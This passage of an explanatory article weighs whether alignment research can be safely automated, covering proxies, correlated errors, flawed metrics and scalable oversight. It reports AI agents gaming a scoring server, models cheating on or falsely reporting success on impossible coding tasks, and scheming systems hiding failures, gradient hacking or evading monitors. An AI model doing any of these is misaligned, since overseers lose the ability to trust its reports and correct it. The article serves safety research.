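1. Nobody can measure directly whether a very capable AI system is aligned, so researchers have to rely on proxies.
2. People make systematic mistakes when they judge what these proxies show.
3. Agents that learn from people's judgements make mistakes that human reviewers tend to miss.
4. Results that share assumptions look stronger together than they are.
5. If the overall assessment is wrong, developers may not find out before the system does serious harm.

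The paper concludes that the plan could mislead developers, but it does not estimate how likely this is. An error could also outlast the round in which it occurred, because a wrongly approved agent would help assess its successor. If later assessments rely on the same wrong assumption, they will repeat the mistake.

### Proxies in place of alignment

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a drug on patients is more informative than testing it in a petri dish, but the patients may die if the drug fails. A developer who wants a more profitable AI system can let it trade virtual money, then real money, and then run a company. Each step is riskier and more informative than the last, but the developer can usually survive a bad result and try again. For alignment, the most direct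 test is to give a very capable system real power and see what it does.

The premise is weaker for current systems, because people already use them. In the discussion below his essay *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, counts everyday use by millions of people among the evidence that models have become more aligned. Everyday use exposes common failures well but reveals much less about rare ones, or about situations that no model has yet been in. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement of its August study that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark, and that audits with Petri are only a proxy for real-world misalignment. Both sides therefore accept this premise for future systems.

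### Judgements that are hard to supervise

A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people nearly always get it right even if they can't say how. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically flawed. The flaws must be systematic because random mistakes would partly cancel over many reviews. One task that may be hard to supervise is deciding how much an experiment on a small model deliberately trained to misbehave reveals about a large model that wasn't.

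Such judgements also occur within routine work. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situation to create, how to interpret an ambiguous response and what to report. Leike thinks that most of these choices don't matter much. He may be right, but it is hard to know in advance which ones do. For example, the order in which the NMR script listed its files seemed unimportant for five years before it turned out to matter.

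Bowkis and colleagues argue that whole fields can misjudge a question, and they cite the ether, a substance that 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. The belief lasted until Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. This example supports the premise, but it also shows that an experiment can help correct a shared mistake. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

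The evidence about alignment research itself is indirect. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Some of them must be wrong, but their disagreement doesn't show that they would all err in the same direction.

A more direct test would be to give safety researchers faulty AI outputs without warning and see how many flaws they catch. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes this, but its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form and is no longer seriously pursuing it. In the most similar attempt so far, Marks and colleagues had several teams of interpretability researchers examine a model with a planted flaw. The premise is plausible, but without a broader test nobody knows how large the problem is.

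### Five reasons why reviewers might miss more

Human research also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in agents' research will be harder to find. There is much more evidence for some of these reasons than for others.

Optimisation pressure has the best support. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. If an agent makes 100 mistakes, and training removes exactly the 80 that reviewers notice, its work is much better but reviewers catch none of the remaining 20. In a related effect, scores in the experiments with reward models kept rising after the quality of the answers had begun to fall. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning "incentivizes not pointing out issues in your own work". Human researchers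 also want to please reviewers, but they don't go through this kind of training after each review.

Good evidence from other tasks also suggests that AI agents make correlated errors. Agents may share weights, training data and training methods, and panels of many AI judges have turned out to be only about as informative as two independent judges.

The volume of research is already growing. Anthropic's August study, for example, included 1,601 methods. Reviewers who have to work quickly are more likely to miss mistakes. More papers also mean more ways for hidden assumptions to overlap, since going from 10 papers to 1,000 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 499,500.

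The evidence is mixed on whether alien mistakes, which don't resemble human ones, are harder to catch. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test would know from the name that it was being tested. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could recognise a test from details that no reviewer would check. The agents in the weak-to-strong study extracted answers from the scoring server by taking the five test examples they were least sure of, trying both possible labels for each, and keeping the one that raised the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted this, but they detected it. An unusual mistake can even be easier to catch than a human one. For example, few human researchers cite papers that don't exist, but a quick search shows when an agent has done so.

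The remaining reason is that agents may produce arguments that people can't follow. This is still mostly a prediction. Wen and colleagues understood their agents' ideas in far less time than they would have needed to come up with them. But they expect agents to produce ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward only the results, so they suggest also training agents to keep their work legible. Anthropic warns that hard-to-verify ideas could eventually lead to an "alien science". Formal proof could partly solve this problem, because software can check a proof that no person could follow, but someone would still have to express the claim about alignment in formal language.

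Bowkis and colleagues also cite tests in which agents received impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Their developers have since released newer models. The tests show that agents can misreport their work, but not how often they would fool a reviewer, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible.

Even if each AI error is harder to find, fewer AI errors than human errors may go undetected. Suppose people make 100 mistakes and reviewers miss 40% of them, while agents doing the same work make 10 and reviewers miss 80%. Reviewers would then miss 40 human mistakes and 8 agent mistakes. The five reasons suggest that reviewers will miss a larger share of AI errors, but concluding that more errors will go undetected also requires an estimate of how many errors agents make.

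### How a flawed metric spreads

People currently invent most of the metrics that agents optimise. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent metrics too, and a flaw in one would affect all the research that used it.

Suppose an agent designs an honesty test that compares a model's answers with the beliefs the model wrote in its working notes, and deducts points for contradictions. Reviewers find the test reasonable and approve it. But a model that writes shorter notes states fewer beliefs that it could contradict, so its score rises even if it is no more honest.

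Twenty projects then each use the test to choose among 150 training methods. A method that makes the model slightly more honest gains 5 points, and one that merely shortens its notes gains 20, so the second method wins. New test questions don't expose the problem because the scoring rule is the same, and rerunning the code gives the same result. The next overall safety assessment counts 20 successful projects, and developers train the next model with a method that makes it harder to monitor.

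The flaw in the metric affects all 3,000 trials, whereas a mistake in one experiment affects only the work that relies on it. Each search also favours the methods that exploit the flaw. Researchers would have to correct the metric and also retest the rejected methods, since the best methods may be among them.

Metrics designed by people can fail in the same way. In the weak-to-strong study, a method that ignored the weak teacher scored well on PGR. The researchers could disqualify it because they knew what PGR was supposed to measure. The danger is greater if an agent invents the metric and nobody understands its purpose well enough to recognise a method that scores well without serving that purpose.

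### False confidence from shared assumptions

An overall assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is correct within its stated uncertainty. For example, ten papers might all assume that training makes a model adopt one of the characters it learned from its training text. In the earlier calculation with ten studies, a 10% doubt about one shared assumption raised the risk from 0.1% to 9%. The mathematics is sound, but nobody has measured how much doubt alignment papers share or how much of it an evaluator would overlook.

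Some overlaps are easy to see, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but others appear only when three or more papers are considered together. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records whether the first shows heads, whether the second does, and whether the two match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. A reviewer who compared papers two at a time could miss this kind of dependency.

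The overlaps between errors in different papers can also change suddenly. For example, many papers might assume that a model can't gradient hack, or behave in ways that steer how training changes it. If a new model learned to do this, all of those papers would become unreliable at once.

Basing the assessment on a few key papers would make the overlaps easier to trace. But if an agent chooses the papers, the assessment depends on the agent's judgement of which ones matter, and that judgement may be just as hard for people to check.

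### Whether a mistake would come to light in time

The swapped columns in Chang's laboratory misled other researchers for about five years, but the field recovered. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on a similar recovery, because a wrong assessment may lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

The strength of this argument depends partly on how much the systems change between generations. If each one is only slightly more capable than the last, a misaligned system might cause small failures first, and developers could learn from them, which would weaken the argument. But a scheming system would have a reason to avoid small failures until it could succeed at something larger. A model that behaves well when it has little power may also behave differently when it has more.

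Developers can improve their chances by deploying a system in stages and allowing time between generations. Carlsmith considers extra time extremely valuable even if agents do most of the alignment research. The premise therefore depends partly on how developers behave, and it is more likely to be true if a company rushes.

### Research with measurable outcomes

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical when an experiment's outcome provides a clear score, and that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Anthropic adds that it deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation". Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to do well on problems with a clear score. But designing good evaluations requires people to judge whether the score reflects alignment, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that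 they can.

Leike argues that people only need to build an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. That system can then work out how to align a superintelligence. People could follow its work because it would be in their own field. If it lacked good judgement about which ideas to pursue, it could try many, keep the interesting results and replicate them repeatedly. Replication would remove lucky results, but not an error in the metric or in an assumption common to every attempt.

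Replying to an early version of the worry about correlated errors, Leike wrote that people would keep checking the important results for some time and could adjust the agents' instructions to avoid errors they had found. This safeguard is sensible but works only for errors people can recognise. Leike also concedes that current methods may not work once people can no longer understand what models do. Researchers would then be optimising against a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

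Anthropic's August study appeared after the paper by Bowkis and colleagues and provides the most substantial practical evidence on the other side. Its methods also worked on tests that the agents had not optimised for, which counts against the idea that agents produce only tricks that fool one benchmark. But people chose the ten failures and the tests, so the study doesn't show how well agents would make those choices. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

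### Carlsmith's conditions for safe automation

Carlsmith, writing a year before Bowkis and colleagues, was more hopeful, largely because he divides alignment research by how people can evaluate it. Some of it aims to improve a numerical score. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which experiments can test an interpretation. Conceptual research, such as working out what could go wrong with a future system, cannot be tested by experiment or formally proved, so people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing.

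Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first, then use large amounts of it to improve the methods for checking conceptual work. For instance, agents could run many experiments on ways of supervising other agents, and study how models work inside and how behaviour on easy tasks carries over to harder ones. People would hand over the work gradually. They might let the agents work without interruption while reviewing the results, and step in only when they found a problem.

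Using AI agents for alignment research is safe only if the agents aren't scheming, developers can detect and prevent scheming, or checks on the agents' work are strong enough to catch deliberate sabotage. Carlsmith regards relying on the third condition as very dangerous and at most a temporary measure. In every case, developers also need enough time, computing power and staff.

Trust in a result also depends on how much people know about the process behind it. A researcher usually has good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to do honest work, which makes the colleague's results easier to trust. Similar evidence about an AI system is harder to get, so people have to examine its results more closely.

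Carlsmith agrees that an overall safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate. He is cautiously optimistic that building the first human-level alignment researcher won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that people can make the necessary judgements.

The boundary between the two kinds of research is also less clear than the plan suggests. A-Lab took real X-ray measurements, but its critics could see what they meant only after questioning the assumption that the crystals were ordered. Asking an AI system to look for missing considerations helps only in part, because a person can investigate any it names but may have no way to confirm a report that nothing is missing.

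Trusting agents gradually also requires a way to decide when an agent has earned more trust. Researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and no agreement on what would be good enough.

### Why testing leaves the assurance work with people

Irving, Korbak and Hilton (2024) had already argued in *Automation collapse* that test results can't replace an argument for why a safety method works. Suppose an AI system invents a way to train safe models, and people judge it only by testing the models it produces. To trust the result, they need good reason to believe that the tests would catch an unsafe model, even though the AI system was trying to do well on them. That takes the same kind of argument they would need for a safety method they had written themselves. Automation may still speed up the research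 enormously, but it doesn't remove the work of assuring safety.

In the August study, for example, agents chose and refined the training methods, mostly starting from published techniques, but confidence in the resulting models depends on benchmarks and audits that people selected. To rely on the winning method in a powerful system, developers would have to explain why those audits would have exposed a dangerous model.

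People could instead read and check the AI system's reasoning about why its method is safe. They would then not rely on test results alone, but they would have to judge new arguments and new kinds of experiment. For example, an agent may detect that an argument is flawed but be unable to point to the flaw in a way people can check. Misleading evidence can also make a safe model look dangerous. An agent could reword a harmless request many times until a mostly aligned model misbehaved, then present this rare case as a sign of misalignment.

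Irving, Korbak and Hilton therefore recommend asking whether a simpler set-up with less automation would be enough. It would be easier to analyse and could use weaker models, which are less likely to be misaligned. They leave the hardest judgements to people. In a later paper, Irving, Bowkis, Buhl and Pfau add that people may make those judgements badly, and that agents trained on the judgements may inherit the mistakes.

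### Whether decision-makers would discount weak evidence

Some critics in the online discussion of the May 2026 paper think it exaggerates the danger of false confidence. People usually give less weight to work from sources they trust less, so readers who know that AI-written research contains errors, but not where, can treat all of it with caution. A million AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand human-written ones. On this view, the main result would be a lot of wasted research.

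This is a reasonable objection, because the argument only works if decision-makers trust the research too much. But the discount has to be about the right size. In the ten-study example, someone who allowed for a 10% chance that the shared assumption was false would put the risk at 9%. If the chance was really 30%, the risk would be 23%. The ten results would look the same in both cases, so decision-makers can't use them to work out which discount is right.

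Discounting new evidence also keeps people close to what they already believed. This protects someone who began cautious, but a developer who was already confident that the next system would be safe could ignore weak evidence altogether and still deploy the system. Someone who wants to deploy the system may also discount favourable results less than unfavourable ones.

### Training on easier tasks

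If human approval is unreliable for a hard task, developers could train agents on an easier one and hope the skill transfers. Suppose they want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They might train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. These predictions are easy to score, and making them accurately could require understanding why models behave as they do.

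Nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over to the harder task without being able to judge that task. If the existing tests don't really measure honesty, an agent could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. Success on other fuzzy tasks doesn't confirm it either. Models write well, for example, but Bowkis and colleagues attribute this to direct feedback, since people can judge writing fairly reliably.

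Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help train agents to evaluate fuzzy work, with imperfect human judgements as the weak teacher. When the agents' best idea did worse on code than on chat, the researchers could see the drop because they had correct answers for the code. They would have no such answers for a new question about alignment. Leike wrote in January that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although much of its 2025 research on scalable oversight had focused on them.

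Researchers can still test the approach on questions that someone can answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training cutoff, and tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. A method that failed these tests would be a poor choice for harder questions. Passing would be weaker evidence that the method works, because today's experts may also get the most important judgements wrong.

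### Breaking judgements into checkable parts

Another remedy is scalable oversight, a group of methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks they can't judge unaided. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about a claim until they disagree about only one step, which a person can check. Other methods divide a question into smaller ones and combine the answers.

Some of the smaller questions will still need judgement. For example, a person might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the next agent. Dividing the task helps if these questions are easier than the original one, but it can't make up for missing expertise. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if the work were divided into small parts and AI systems debated it for them. He expects research at the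 level of top human experts to be much easier to supervise than superhuman research.

A critic who works on testing physical AI systems argues that part of the problem is easier than the paper suggests. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them the tests cover, and keep searching for kinds of situations they have missed. This replaces one broad judgement with many measurements, but those measurements can't show that the list is complete or that good behaviour in the tests is evidence of alignment.

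Combining the answers is harder. In a debate, the smaller claims are steps in a logical argument, but an overall safety assessment combines probabilities, and the doubts behind them may overlap, as in the ten-study example. Bowkis and colleagues say existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to account for this overlap.

One proposal is for researchers to periodically have an agent condense a large body of work into a few new studies that people can check closely. The agent would be scored on how well another agent could predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone. This would save reviewers time and leave fewer results to combine. But if the original papers shared a mistake, the agent would score best by preserving it in the new studies.

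Safety engineers have also proposed mapping the links between pieces of evidence with Bayesian belief networks, which record how the probability of each claim depends on others. Such a map can include only the links someone has thought of, and its probabilities may stop being valid when conditions change. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used models of how often mortgages would default together. They estimated the correlations largely from years when house prices were rising, and the estimates failed when prices fell across the United States.
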